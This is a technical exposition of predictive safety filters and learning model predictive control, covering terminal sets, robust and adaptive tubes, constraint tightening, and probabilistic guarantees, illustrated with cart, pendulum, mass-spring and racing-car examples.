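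A stricter design could account for the jumps in the steady state. The square root of V can serve as the car's distance from the steady state, which makes the terminal set every state within a distance of 1. If the controller brings every such state to within 0.9 in one step, the car stays in the set when the steady state jumps by up to 0.1. On a track with sharper transitions, the designer would need a controller that converges faster or a road model in which the curvature changes gradually.

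Two features of the implementation weaken the guarantee further. The filter selects the curvature for the end of its plan by estimating how far ahead the car will be, using the throttle command and the length of the horizon. It also treats the terminal constraint as soft, so a plan may end outside the set with a penalty. The car's behaviour on the track is therefore evidence about the whole system, and only indirect evidence about the invariance of the ellipsoid.

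### Proofs for nonlinear sets and sets from samples

To prove that a nonlinear system stays in the region V ≤ 1, one needs an upper bound on V after the next step. Sum-of-squares programming can provide one if the dynamics are polynomials. Write f(x) for the next state under the terminal controller. The program looks for a polynomial s(x) such that both s(x) and

1 − V(f(x)) − s(x)(1 − V(x))

are sums of squares of other polynomials. Sums of squares are never negative, and 1 − V(x) is not negative inside the region, so V(f(x)) cannot exceed 1 there. This covers every state in the region, with no gaps between samples.

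The search for these polynomials is again a semidefinite program, but its size grows quickly with the number of variables. For an expression of degree six, the program involves a matrix with 84 rows for six variables and 969 for sixteen. The racing car's tyre model contains sines and arctangents, so a designer would first have to replace it with a polynomial and bound the error. Tearle and colleagues mention sum-of-squares programming, data-based methods and active learning as ways to approximate safe sets that would take too much computation to find exactly.

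A terminal set fitted to data needs some argument about states or disturbances missing from the data. Wabersich and Zeilinger gave a statistical argument for their linear scheme. They sampled the difference between the model's prediction and the real next state, and looked for a small ellipsoid that met the invariance condition for every sample. A theorem about random sampling relates the number of samples to the chance that an unseen disturbance breaks the condition. In a simulation of a mass on a spring, they used 600 samples and report that the condition holds with a probability of 0.97. They used the resulting ellipsoid as the first terminal set, since a small set is enough at the start if the filter can enlarge it later.

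### Adding states from which the filter has already planned

Each plan the filter finds shows that the plan's starting state is safe. Suppose the cart's filter has N = 2 and uses the resting states as its terminal set. At (7, 2), it finds a plan to brake fully twice, moving through (9, 1) to (10, 0). The filter can store the states along this plan and from then on accept any plan that ends in one of them.

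A cart at (0, 4) needs four steps to stop, so a two-step filter with the original terminal set cannot find a plan for it. With the stored states added to that set, the filter can plan to brake through (4, 3) to (7, 2), and the stored plan then brings the cart to rest from there.

For linear systems, the filter can also add the convex hull of the stored states, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Suppose the filter has the braking plan from (7, 2) and another plan that leaves the cart at rest at (3, 0). The state halfway between the two starting points is (5, 1). Averaging the two plans' inputs gives −0.5 at both steps, which takes the cart from (5, 1) through (6, 0.5) to (6.5, 0). These are the averages of the corresponding states in the two plans.

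The same argument works for any weights and any number of plans. If the model is linear, a weighted average of its trajectories is also a trajectory of the model. If the constraint sets are convex, the averaged states and inputs are permitted, and if the terminal set is convex too, the averaged plan ends inside it. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's formulation, if the optimization problem is convex, the set of states for which it is feasible is also convex, so it contains the convex hull of all the states from which the filter has found a plan.

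The result has two versions. The first adds to the terminal set the measured states from which the problem had a solution. The enlarged set need not be invariant, so the filter still needs its last plan as a backup. The second adds the states inside the plans, which preserves invariance and hence recursive feasibility. In both versions, the filter can repeat the procedure with the enlarged terminal set only if that set is convex.

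They tested the second version on the simulated mass and spring, which has two state variables, with a horizon of 10 steps. The terminal set for the model without disturbances began as a single point, the resting state, and grew after every step. They plotted it after 100 and 115 steps and report that by step 115 it covered a significant part of the state space. They give no percentages, and with only two state variables, a short run can reach most of the region.

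Didier and colleagues measured the gain in larger systems, chains of masses joined by springs. Their filter also narrows the range of the unknown spring constants as it collects data, so the table shows the two effects separately. It gives the volume of the feasible set as a share of the volume the constraints permit.

| System | At the start | After learning the spring constants | After also enlarging the terminal set |
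|---|---|---|---|
| 3 masses, 6 state variables | 62% | 75% | 79% |
| 8 masses, 16 state variables | 24% | 48% | 53% |

Enlarging the terminal set increased the volume of the feasible set by about 5 percent in the smaller system and 10 percent in the larger one. Using the better model increased it much more. These figures come from one 30-second simulation for each system. A larger terminal set helps only at states from which the plans could not reach the old one, so its benefit depends on how short the horizon is.

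The convex hull used for the enlargement is also an explicit region inside the filter's implicit safe set. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest describing this region to the learning agent so that it can stay away from the boundary and avoid chattering.

### Terminal sets from completed runs

Learning model predictive control (learning MPC) applies a similar idea to a machine that repeats a task. It is a controller with its own objective, not a filter. Rosolia and Borrelli developed it for tasks such as racing, where nobody knows the best trajectory beforehand. Each run starts from the same state, x_S, and must reach the same target, x_F, where the system can rest.

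The method needs one successful initial run, which can be slow. A racing car, for example, can follow the track at low speed. The controller stores every state from every completed run in what Rosolia and Borrelli call the sampled safe set. Each stored state is safe because the recorded inputs led from it to the target without violating a constraint. The controller also stores each state's cost-to-go, which is the cost of the rest of that run. If several runs passed through the same state, it keeps the lowest value.

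In run j, the controller plans N steps ahead and requires the plan to end in a state stored from the earlier runs. It minimizes

h(x_0, u_0) + … + h(x_(N−1), u_(N−1)) + Q(x_N),

where h is the cost of one step and Q is the stored cost-to-go. It then applies the first input and plans again, as in ordinary MPC. When the run is complete, its states join the sampled safe set.

Suppose the cart has to go from rest at p = 0 to rest at p = 10 in as few steps as possible. In the first run, it accelerates to a speed of 1, coasts to (9, 1) and brakes, which takes 11 steps. The table shows the second run, with N = 4.

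| Steps taken | State | End of the plan | Recorded steps from there to the target | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (5, 1) | 5 | 9 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | (8, 1) | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | (9, 1) | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | (3, 3) | (10, 0) | 0 | 7 |

The second run takes seven steps, the fewest possible. The cart reaches a speed of 3, although it never exceeded 1 in the first run. The recorded states restrict only where each plan ends, so a plan can pass through unrecorded states before then.

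The proof that the problem stays solvable resembles the one for the filter, with the recorded inputs serving as the terminal controller. At the start of a run, the first N steps of an earlier run are a valid plan. At each later step, the controller can drop the first input of its current plan and append the input recorded at the plan's final state, which leads to another stored state. For example, if the plan ends at (5, 1), the recorded input 0 extends it to (6, 1).

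The cost cannot rise from one run to the next, provided the model is exact. Let J(j) be the cost of run j, and let J* be the cost of the best plan at its start. The previous run consists of N steps followed by a stored remainder, so it is one of the options that the controller compares, and J* is at most J(j−1). After each step, the extended plan costs less than the old one by at least the cost of the step just taken. Adding up these reductions over the whole run shows that J(j) is at most J*. Hence

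J(j) ≤ J* ≤ J(j−1).

Rosolia and Borrelli tested the method on a system with the cart's dynamics, limits of ±4 on position and speed, and a cost equal to the sum of the squared states and inputs. The cost fell from 57.20 in the initial run to 49.93 in the next and settled at 49.92, which matched the exact optimum. In a second simulation, the time a simplified car took to drive around an obstacle fell from 39 steps to 16 within four runs. The method guarantees only that each run is no worse than the previous one. On nonconvex problems, the runs may settle on a trajectory that is only locally optimal.

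### Why averaging works for linear systems only

The sampled safe set consists of separate points, and the controller must end its plan at one of them. This makes the optimization a mixed-integer program, which combines continuous variables with discrete choices and is slow to solve even for linear systems. Rosolia and Borrelli (2017), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks*, replaced the points with their convex hull and interpolated the cost-to-go between them. For a linear system with convex constraints and a convex cost, both guarantees still hold, because the recorded inputs can be averaged in the same way as the filter's plans. They report that this reduced computation by several orders of magnitude.

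The argument fails for a nonlinear system because the average of two inputs need not lead to the average of the two next states. In the simplified car model, heading is an input. Suppose two runs passed through the same point at a speed of 1, one heading north and the other south. Their next positions are one unit north and one unit south, which average to the starting point. The average heading, east, moves the car one unit east, and no other heading would keep it at the starting point either. Obstacles are also a problem because the hull contains an obstacle if one run passed it on the left and another on the right.

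Rosolia and Borrelli say that designers can still use convex hulls for nonlinear systems, but in general lose the guarantees. They add that disturbances remove all the guarantees of the basic method, because a run that succeeded under one set of disturbances might have failed under another. Later work restored guarantees under disturbances for linear systems. *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems* (2019) uses sets that remain invariant despite the disturbances, and shows that the convex hull of the sets from all earlier runs is also invariant because the system is linear. *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks* (2019) also updates the terminal set after each run, so the region from which the controller can complete the task grows.

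### Racing with recorded laps

Racing became the main test of learning MPC on nonlinear systems. *Autonomous Racing using Learning Model Predictive Control* (2016) applied the method to a section of a race track. *Learning How to Autonomously Race a Car* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2019) then ran it on a 1:10-scale car on an oval track and an L-shaped one. The car first drove two laps at a constant speed of about 1.2 metres per second, and then learning MPC took over.

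At each step, this version selects the 20 nearest stored states from each of the last two laps and uses their convex hull as the terminal set. A small hull limits the error from averaging, since a nonlinear system is nearly linear over a short distance. The cost-to-go of each stored state is the time the car took to reach the finish line from there. The controller also learns its model of the car from the recorded laps, by fitting linear models to the data nearest each predicted state.

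Lap times fell until they settled after 29 laps. By then the car was cutting corners, braking before bends and accelerating out of them. Its sideways acceleration came close to 1 g, which Rosolia and Borrelli take to be about the limit of the tyres' grip. With a horizon of 12 steps and 10 control steps per second, solving each optimization problem took less than 10 milliseconds on average. An earlier version, which approximated the safe set with polynomials, took 90 milliseconds.

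These results show that local hulls can work well on a nonlinear vehicle at the limit of its grip, but they do not confirm the safety proof, which assumes an exact model and, for hulls, linear dynamics. *Learning Model Predictive Control with Error Dynamics Regression for Autonomous Racing* (2023) examined how sensitive the method is to its tuning, particularly to how wide a range of stored data is used to fit the model. In simulation, a version that learns its model's error was more stable across different settings than the earlier method. The comparison on a physical car consisted of two sets of 10 runs of at most 20 laps. In at least one of the settings, both versions completed all 20 laps and improved their lap times by similar amounts.

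A predictive safety filter can use the terminal set of learning MPC without its objective. The feasibility proof does not involve the cost, so the filter can require its plans to end in a stored state, ignore the cost-to-go and choose the plan whose first input is closest to u_L. The cart's recorded runs end at rest, which gives the filter a backup for all future time. If the recording of each lap ends at the finish line, a racing filter would also need a safe way to continue past the line.

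Wabersich and Zeilinger describe their way of enlarging the terminal set as conceptually similar to Rosolia and Borrelli's, but the two methods collect different data. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter can add states from a braking plan that the machine never carried out, so its terminal set can grow during a run. The safety of those states depends on how accurate the model's predictions are. Rosolia and Borrelli use states from completed runs, in which the real machine reached the target from each stored state at least once, under the disturbances it met on the way.

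## Guarantees when the model error is bounded

If the filter's only remaining plan slows the car to exactly 15 metres per second at the bend, and a gust leaves the car 0.1 metres per second faster than predicted, the filter has no plan left. The nominal proof assumes an exact model, so it does not cover this case. Wabersich and Zeilinger warn that even minor deviations from the model can make a predictive safety filter fail.

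The standard way to handle bounded model error is constraint tightening. The filter plans with stricter limits than the real ones, which leaves a margin to cover the error. The designer needs a bound on the error and a rule for setting the margin at each step of the plan.

### A tube around the plan

For a linear system, the model with errors is

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + w(k),

where the disturbance w can take any value in a bounded set W. It can represent gusts as well as mistakes in the model. It can even cover a nonlinear machine, if W is large enough to contain the difference between the linear prediction and the real next state for every permitted state and input.

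The filter plans as if there were no disturbance. Its planned states z and planned inputs v follow z(k+1) = Az(k) + Bv(k), and the real state is the planned state plus an error, x = z + e. If the machine applied v alone, the errors could build up from step to step. It therefore adds feedback on the error:

u = v + K(x − z).

Subtracting the planned motion from the real one gives e(k+1) = (A + BK)e(k) + w(k). The plan does not appear in this equation, so the designer can calculate before the machine runs how large the error can become.

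The designer looks for a set Ω that the error e between the real and planned states never leaves. Whenever e is in Ω, (A + BK)e + w must also be in Ω for every w in W. Copies of Ω centred on the planned states form a tube that contains the real trajectory. The whole tube must satisfy the constraints, so the planned states must lie in X shrunk by Ω, the set of states z for which z + e is in X for every e in Ω. The feedback also uses some of the available input, so the planned inputs must lie in U shrunk by KΩ.

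Suppose unknown pushes change the cart's velocity by up to 0.1 at each step. For a position error a and a velocity error b, the feedback −a − 2b cancels each push within two steps. The position error then never exceeds 0.1, and the feedback uses at most 0.3 of the input. Planned positions must therefore stay at or below 9.9, and planned inputs between −0.7 and 0.7.

The choice of K is a trade-off between reserved input and position error. With the gentler feedback −0.25a − b, the cart needs to reserve only 0.15 of its input, but the position error can reach 0.4.

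Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 linear scheme uses such a tube. Its plan may start from any z_0 within Ω of the measured state x and must end in S_f shrunk by Ω. The filter minimizes the distance between u_L and the input it will apply, v_0 + K(x − z_0).

At (5, 2), when the agent proposes +1, this filter with the stronger feedback brakes at about −0.27, whereas the nominal filter let the cart coast. Any filter would have to brake at −0.2 or harder to withstand the worst pushes. The remaining 0.07 of braking comes from using a fixed tube.

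The proof that the problem stays solvable differs from the nominal proof in only one step. The real next state differs from the planned state z_1 by an error in Ω, so the next plan may start from z_1.

Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that from any state in the feasible set, the filter satisfies the constraints at every future step, whatever the agent proposes and for every sequence of disturbances in W. This version of the theorem requires a terminal set that is invariant for the planned motion. Another version allows any safe terminal set that contains Ω, provided that the filter also applies the feedback while it follows its stored plan. Neither version covers disturbances outside W.

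### A test with wrong parameters

They tested the scheme on the simulated mass and spring for which they had fitted an ellipsoid to 600 samples. The filter's model had a 20 percent error in the mass, spring and damper parameters, which was the only source of disturbance. The ellipsoid served as both Ω and the terminal set, so they did not need to derive W. The horizon was 20 steps.

The proposed input was a sum of two sine waves, meant to produce informative data about the system. Without the filter, the system violated the constraints within the first few steps. The filter kept the system within them and changed the input only near the boundary of the safe set.

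The published matrices show how much the tube restricted the plans. The position error could reach 0.15, which is modest against a position limit of 1. But the feedback could need about 1.4 of the 2.5 units of available input, so a fairly ordinary modelling error left only about 1.1 units, less than half, for planning.

The probability of 0.97 that Wabersich and Zeilinger report for this ellipsoid refers to the invariance condition under a single new disturbance, not to the safety of a whole run. If 3 percent of disturbances broke the condition and each step drew a new one independently, a run of 100 steps would meet at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. Such a disturbance need not do harm, since the error may be well inside Ω when it arrives, so 0.97 is not a direct estimate of how often the system would stay within its constraints.

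### Tightening that grows along the plan

In a nonlinear system, how an error develops depends on the plan. For example, the same steering error moves a fast car further off course than a slow one. A single Ω that works around every plan may therefore be very large or hard to find. In their paper on nonlinear systems, Wabersich and Zeilinger instead start every plan from the measured state, where the error is zero, and tighten the limits a little more at each later step. They adapted this rule from work by Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer on robust MPC.

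The rule relies on local incremental stabilizability, which means that a machine close to a planned trajectory can steer back towards it at a guaranteed rate, using a correction no larger than a fixed multiple of its distance from the plan. Formally, there is a function V(x, z) that lies between two fixed multiples of the squared distance between the real state x and the planned state z. Some controller can reduce V to at most ρ times its previous value at each step, where ρ is less than 1. Because V scales roughly with the squared distance, the distance shrinks by a factor of about √ρ per step.

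If the designer scales every constraint so that its limit is 1, the planned state at step i must stay below 1 − ε_i, where

ε_i = ε(1 − √ρ^i)/(1 − √ρ).

This is the sum ε + √ρ ε + … + √ρ^(i−1) ε. The number ε must be large enough to cover the effect of one step's model error on any constraint.

The sum has exactly the right form for the feasibility proof. Suppose the machine takes one step and ends up slightly off its plan. From there, it could steer back towards the old plan, and after i more steps the remaining deviation would use up at most √ρ^i ε of any limit. The old plan stayed below 1 − ε_(i+1) at that point. The new plan therefore stays below

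1 − ε_(i+1) + √ρ^i ε = 1 − ε_i,

which is the limit that applies to it. The steering controller appears only in this proof, and nobody has to compute it, whereas the linear scheme applies its feedback K to the machine.

The new plan is one step shorter than the old one because Wabersich and Zeilinger require the terminal set to be safe but not necessarily invariant. If the filter finds no plan of full length, it uses a shorter one, and the machine reaches S_f after at most N such steps.

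In the pendulum study, ρ is 0.99, ε is 0.02 and N is 20. The limits shrink by 2 percent after one step, by about 20 percent after ten and by about 38 percent at the last step. The terminal set contains states within 30 degrees of hanging straight down, moving at no more than 30 degrees per second. With the 38 percent reduction, the plan has to end within about 19 degrees of hanging straight down, at no more than about 19 degrees per second.

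A machine that recovers faster needs much less tightening. With ρ = 0.5 and the same ε, the total tightening would level off at about 7 percent. With ρ = 0.99, it would keep growing, and a horizon of 58 steps would leave no permitted states at the end of the plan. A longer horizon can therefore rule out a plan, which never happens in the nominal problem.

### Keeping plans where the model is accurate

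A single error bound for the whole state space has to cover the regions where the model is worst. A model learned from data may be accurate near its training data and poor elsewhere, so a single bound could be so large that it leaves the filter with almost no feasible plans.

Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore limit the error the filter must tolerate and restrict its plans to regions where the model meets that limit. For each state and input, the learned model gives a set of plausible errors. At every step of the plan, this set must fit inside a permitted error set, which shrinks along the plan at the same rate as the other limits. The filter can then use a small ε, but it must stay out of poorly known regions. As the agent collects data near the edge of the known region, the plausible errors there shrink and the filter allows plans that go further.

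The safety theorem guarantees deterministically that the filter never violates a constraint if the real error lies in the plausible set at every step. The probability that the whole run is safe is therefore at least the probability that this condition holds.

However, the theorem shows only that for every ε there is some model error small enough to tolerate. Its proof bounds that error using constants of the nonlinear system that a designer will rarely know. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest using simulation to find a workable bound. The designer draws many starting states and many plausible versions of the model, simulates the filtered system for each, and reduces the permitted error until every run stays within the tightened limits. They also chose the tightening for the pendulum by sampling, so the pendulum test relies on statistical evidence as well as the theorem.

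### Two versions of the pendulum study

The pendulum's motor was too weak to lift it directly, so the agent had to swing it back and forth. The agent learned to do this in eight episodes, without passing 185 degrees. Its policy applied full torque in one direction, then switched once to full torque in the other, so it had to learn only when to switch.

The confidence constraint in this test was fairly weak. Before tightening, it required the standard deviations of the two predicted state variables to sum to at most 0.02. A normally distributed error exceeds one standard deviation about a third of the time, so the constraint does not by itself support a high probability of safety.

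The journal *Automatica* published a revised version of the work in 2021 as *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*. The later preprint under that title, by Wabersich and Zeilinger, changes the theorem and the test.

The theorem now also requires a limit, proportional to ε, on how quickly the size of the plausible errors changes between states. This is needed because the new plan passes through slightly different states from the old one, where the plausible errors may be larger. Reducing the permitted error does not solve this problem, because it brings the two plans closer together but reduces the room for extra uncertainty in the same proportion. The first version had claimed that a small enough permitted error always suffices.

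If the designer does not know how fast the machine can recover, the later preprint suggests a cautious choice of ρ close to 1 and ε close to 1/N. The limits then shrink almost linearly and reach nearly zero at the end of the plan. The new pendulum test follows this advice.

| | First preprint | Later preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted angles | −60 to 185 degrees | −90 to 190 degrees |
| Horizon | 20 steps of 0.05 s | 50 steps of 0.02 s |
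| ρ and ε | 0.99 and 0.02 | 0.999 and 0.02 |
| Tightening at the last step, from the formula | 38% | 99% |
| Confidence constraint before tightening | The two standard deviations add up to at most 0.02 | About 2.4 standard deviations is at most 0.02 for each variable |
| Result | Swing-up after 8 episodes | Cautious motion with 10 initial data points, full swing-up with 18,000 |

The stricter settings, with a target probability of 0.95, make the safety claim more credible, but the filter needed far more data before it allowed the full swing. The formula also required the filter's plans to end within about 0.4 degrees of hanging straight down, although the terminal set still extended to 30 degrees. Wabersich and Zeilinger again chose the tightening experimentally, by simulating systems drawn from the learned model.

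### Learning the parameters while the filter runs

A fixed tube must allow for every error initially considered possible, even after measurements have provided evidence against most of them. Didier and colleagues address this with an adaptive scheme for linear systems. They write the system matrices as A(θ) and B(θ), where θ is a list of unknown constants such as spring stiffnesses. The designer supplies an initial set Θ_0 that contains the true θ, and a separate bound W on the disturbances.

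After every step, the filter discards each value of θ that could not have produced the measured transition under any disturbance in W. This is called set-membership estimation. Suppose the cart's brakes have an unknown strength θ between 0.8 and 1.2, so that an input u changes the velocity by θu, and pushes change it by at most 0.05. If the cart brakes with u = −1, and the brakes and the push together reduce its velocity by 0.9, from 2 to 1.1, then θ must be between 0.85 and 0.95.

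If the cart had applied only u = −0.1, the same push could have masked a difference in θ of up to 0.5 in either direction, and the filter's estimate would not have improved. The scheme guarantees that the estimate never gets worse, but how fast it improves depends on the inputs the agent applies.

Didier and colleagues prove that the feasible set never shrinks as the filter updates its set of possible θ. The true θ is consistent with every measurement, so the filter never discards it, and each new set lies inside the previous one. A plan that satisfies the constraints for every θ in the old set therefore also does so for every θ in the new one. If the terminal set meets a robust invariance condition, the problem also stays solvable at every step. Otherwise, the filter may have to fall back on its last plan.

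These guarantees depend on W containing every disturbance that occurs. If the cart's true brake strength θ is 0.9 and it receives a push of 0.1, twice the assumed maximum, a full braking step may reduce the velocity by only 0.8. The filter would then set the upper bound on θ to 0.85, permanently excluding the true value.

Each measurement can add faces to the set of possible parameters, which would make the optimization increasingly slow. Didier and colleagues avoid this by enclosing the set in a box with equal sides. They find the smallest and largest possible values of each parameter by solving two linear programs. Their tube has a fixed shape, but the optimization chooses its centre and size at every step. The problem is still a quadratic program if the sets involved are polytopes.

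This tube has an advantage even before the filter learns anything. The 2018 scheme treats uncertain spring stiffness as a disturbance, so W has to cover the error from the worst stiffness at the spring's greatest extension. The adaptive scheme takes into account that a wrong stiffness causes no error while the spring is at its natural length. In the simulated chain of three masses, its initial feasible set filled 62 percent of the permitted volume, compared with 38 percent for the 2018 scheme.

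In the larger test, with 16 state variables and seven unknown spring constants, solving each problem took an average of 340 milliseconds. This was longer than the 200-millisecond control period, so the filter could not have run in real time on the computer used. The three-mass version took 6 milliseconds.

Didier and colleagues also extend the scheme to nonlinear systems. The guarantee is again deterministic if the designer can calculate a set that is certain to contain the next state and that never grows when the parameter set shrinks.

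### Optimizing the tube along with the plan

The schemes so far fix the tube's feedback, or the rate of tightening, before the machine runs, but the cart would benefit from changing its feedback as it moves. Near the wall, the stronger feedback would keep the position error to 0.1. Further away, the cart has room for an error of 0.4, so it could use the gentler feedback, which leaves more input for the plan.

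A filter can instead optimize the feedback together with the plan at every step. Optimizing the feedback gains directly is difficult because they multiply errors that depend on them, which makes the problem non-convex. System level synthesis avoids this by optimizing the responses of all later states and inputs to each disturbance. The joint problem is then convex for a linear system with convex constraints. The 2022 safety filter based on system level synthesis brought this approach to predictive filters. Its drawback is that the number of responses to optimize grows with the square of the horizon.

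Recent work aims to make online tube optimization fast enough for control. *Riccati-ZORO* (2025) uses a heuristic to optimize the feedback laws inside robust and stochastic MPC. A heuristic can be acceptable if the calculated tube width is a true upper bound. Poorly chosen feedback then makes the tube wider than necessary but does not invalidate it. *Safe Large-Scale Robust Nonlinear MPC in Milliseconds via Reachability-Constrained System Level Synthesis* (2026) applies system level synthesis to large nonlinear problems and runs the optimization on a graphics processor.

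Both are general methods for robust MPC. A safety filter could use their constraints and keep its own objective, but its designer would still have to show that the filter's optimization problem stays solvable from one step to the next.

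## Guarantees in probability and learned dynamics models

A robust filter needs a bound on how large the disturbance can be. Engineers often model noise with a normal distribution, which has no largest value, so a tube wide enough for 99.99 percent of disturbances still does not cover the other 0.01 percent. Filters for such systems can guarantee safety only with a stated probability. A figure of 99 percent may be the probability that a single step is safe, that a whole run is safe, or that the error bound holds.

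### Three guarantees that are easy to confuse

A per-step guarantee, or chance constraint, means that the system satisfies a constraint at each step with probability at least p. A whole-run guarantee means that it satisfies every constraint at every step of the run with probability at least p. A conditional guarantee means that it never violates a constraint as long as the model error stays within a bound estimated from data, where p is the probability that the bound is correct.

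If a system has a 99 percent probability of being safe at each step and the steps are independent, the probability that it completes 1,000 steps without a violation is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 percent. At ten steps per second, 1,000 steps take 100 seconds.

Real errors are rarely independent. A car that is off its planned path at one step is usually still off it at the next, so violations cluster and more runs have none than if errors were independent. The per-step guarantee does not determine how many runs are free of violations, but it limits the expected number of violating steps to 10 in 1,000. That may be acceptable for a room that gets slightly too warm, but not for a car beside a wall.

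A designer can get a 99 percent guarantee for a run of 1,000 steps by requiring 99.999 percent at each step, because the chance of at least one violation is at most the sum of the chances at each step. This is true whether or not violations at different steps are independent. A guarantee that is conditional on the error bound holding does not weaken with time if the bound covers all states and inputs.

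### From a probability to a margin

Suppose the constraint is aᵀx ≤ b and the real state x is the planned state z plus a normally distributed error e, with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. Then aᵀe is also normal, with standard deviation √(aᵀΣa), and the probability of satisfying the constraint is

Φ((b − aᵀz)/√(aᵀΣa)),

where Φ(s) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most s. This probability is at least p exactly when

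aᵀz ≤ b − Φ⁻¹(p)·√(aᵀΣa).

The filter therefore tightens the constraint by Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations. The table compares this multiplier with the one needed if the designer knows only the mean and variance of the error.

| Probability per step | Multiplier for a normal error | Multiplier for any error with this mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.64 | 4.36 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 9.95 |
| 99.999% | 4.26 | 316 |

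Suppose random pushes change the cart's velocity with a standard deviation of 0.05. With the feedback that cancels each push within two steps, its position error has the same standard deviation. If the errors are normal, the planned position must stay at or below 9.88 for a 99 percent guarantee at each step, and at or below 9.79 for 99.999 percent. The stricter limit gives a 99 percent guarantee over 1,000 steps and uses only another 0.1 of track. If the designer knows only the variance, the cart must stay 15.8 away from the wall for the same guarantee. The smaller margin relies on the normal distribution being accurate for pushes that occur once in 100,000 steps, which few data sets can confirm.

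### Keeping the problem solvable under unbounded noise

These margins do not ensure that the filter will find a plan at the next step. Suppose the cart brakes fully from (7, 2), which should take it to (9, 1), but a push takes it to (9, 1.2). Its next position will be 10.2 whatever input is applied, so a filter that plans from the measured state has no solution. A designer could leave room for a push of 0.2, but if the pushes have a standard deviation of 0.05, a larger one occurs about once in 32,000 steps, or once an hour at ten steps per second. Over a long enough run, some push will exceed any fixed margin. Many stochastic MPC schemes allow for this by adding a recovery procedure.

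*Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) avoids the problem by planning from a simulated state. The simulated state z starts at the measured state and follows the planned inputs through the linear model, without noise. Each new plan starts from the current z, regardless of the real state x. As in a deterministic tube, the filter adds feedback on the error e = x − z and chooses the plan that brings the applied input as close as possible to u_L. Because no noise enters z, the shifted-plan proof for an exact model applies unchanged, and the planning problem always stays solvable.

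The error's equation again does not contain the plan, so the designer can calculate a probabilistic reachable set R beforehand. If the error starts at zero, it lies in R with probability at least p at each step. The filter keeps z within X shrunk by R, so x is in X with probability at least p at each step. Unlike the 2018 linear scheme, the filter of Wabersich and colleagues cannot reset z to a convenient value near the measured state, because resetting would make the error depend on earlier plans and the calculated probability would no longer apply.

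This is a per-step guarantee, and it has two practical drawbacks. First, we can no longer infer anything about the real machine from whether the problem is solvable. If a push carries the cart to 10.3 while z is at 9.8, the solver still finds a plan, even though the cart has gone through the wall. Second, the theorem allows the input to exceed its limit with a small probability. A motor that cannot exceed the limit would then deliver less than the feedback commands, and the error would no longer follow the equation on which R depends.

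Wabersich and colleagues treat noise and model error separately when sizing R. For the noise, they calculate the covariance at which the error settles and use an ellipsoid centered at zero. With six state variables and a probability of 98 percent, the ellipsoid extends 3.9 standard deviations if the noise is normally distributed and 17.3 if they know only its variance.

One way to bound the model error is to fit a linear model by Bayesian regression, which gives a probability distribution over the model's parameters. The method takes a region that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability and finds the largest prediction error that any parameters in that region could cause. The difference between two linear models' predictions grows without limit as the state grows, so the method has to assume that the error stays bounded far outside the permitted states.

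If the noise set and the parameter region each have a probability of 99 percent, the combined set has a probability of about 98 percent. The noise risk recurs because new noise arrives at every step, whereas the true parameters are either inside or outside the region for the whole run.

### A simulated car on a narrow road

Wabersich and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated car that had to learn to follow a winding path without straying more than a metre from the centre of the road. They computed the model and a 98 percent reachable set from 30 seconds of driving. Each plan covered three seconds and had to end with the car driving straight along the centre line. The learning method, which had no safety guarantee of its own, adjusted a linear steering and acceleration rule after each episode.

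The filter kept the car on the road in all of the first 30 episodes, while the car without it left the road in many of them. A 98 percent guarantee would have allowed violations at an average of 36 of the roughly 1,800 steps, so the filter was more cautious than it had to be. Over 100 repetitions, the filtered car learned slightly more slowly and ended with slightly worse performance on average.

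The margin affected acceleration most, cutting the planned forward acceleration from 2 metres per second squared to 0.44, while the permitted distance from the centre fell only from 1 metre to 0.87. The procedure for bounding the model error assumes a linear system, but the simulated car is nonlinear. The result supports the method as a whole but does not confirm the 98 percent figure.

### Error bounds from Gaussian processes

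A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a prediction and a standard deviation for every state and input. The standard deviation is small near the training data and grows away from it. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues use a Gaussian process to learn the difference g between a known approximate model h and the real dynamics. Their controller plans one trajectory for performance and another that returns to a safe region, and both start with the same input. A safety filter can instead combine the return trajectory and its error bounds with the filter's usual objective.

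Koller and colleagues aim for a guarantee that covers the whole run, and explicitly contrast it with chance constraints. They assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true g stays within β standard deviations σ of the prediction μ for every prediction the controller ever uses. The system is safe as long as this bound holds, so it is safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ.

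A theorem supplies β if g is smooth in a particular sense. The Gaussian process uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and g must be a combination of such kernel functions with a total size, or norm, of at most B. Then

β = B + 4λ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where λ describes the measurement noise and γ is the most information that the measurements could provide about g. Suppose B = 2, λ = 0.1 and γ = 10. For δ = 5 percent, β is 3.50, and for δ = 0.1 percent it is only 3.69. If the designer doubles B, however, β rises to 5.50. High confidence is cheap once B is right, but B itself is a judgement about a function that nobody knows. No finite data set can establish it, because g might have a sharp peak between two measurements.

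The bound applies to one prediction from a known state. After one step, the state could be anywhere in a small region, and the next prediction must cover all of it. Koller and colleagues enclose the region in an ellipsoid and carry it through the horizon as follows:

- They linearize h at the centre of the ellipsoid and treat g as constant, equal to μ at the centre. This turns the ellipsoid into another ellipsoid.
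- They add the error βσ + ½L₁r² + L₂r for each state variable. Here r is the greatest distance from the centre to the edge, L₁ limits how fast the slope of h changes, and L₂ limits how fast g changes.
- They enclose these errors, which form a box, in an ellipsoid, and then enclose the sum of the two ellipsoids in a single larger one.

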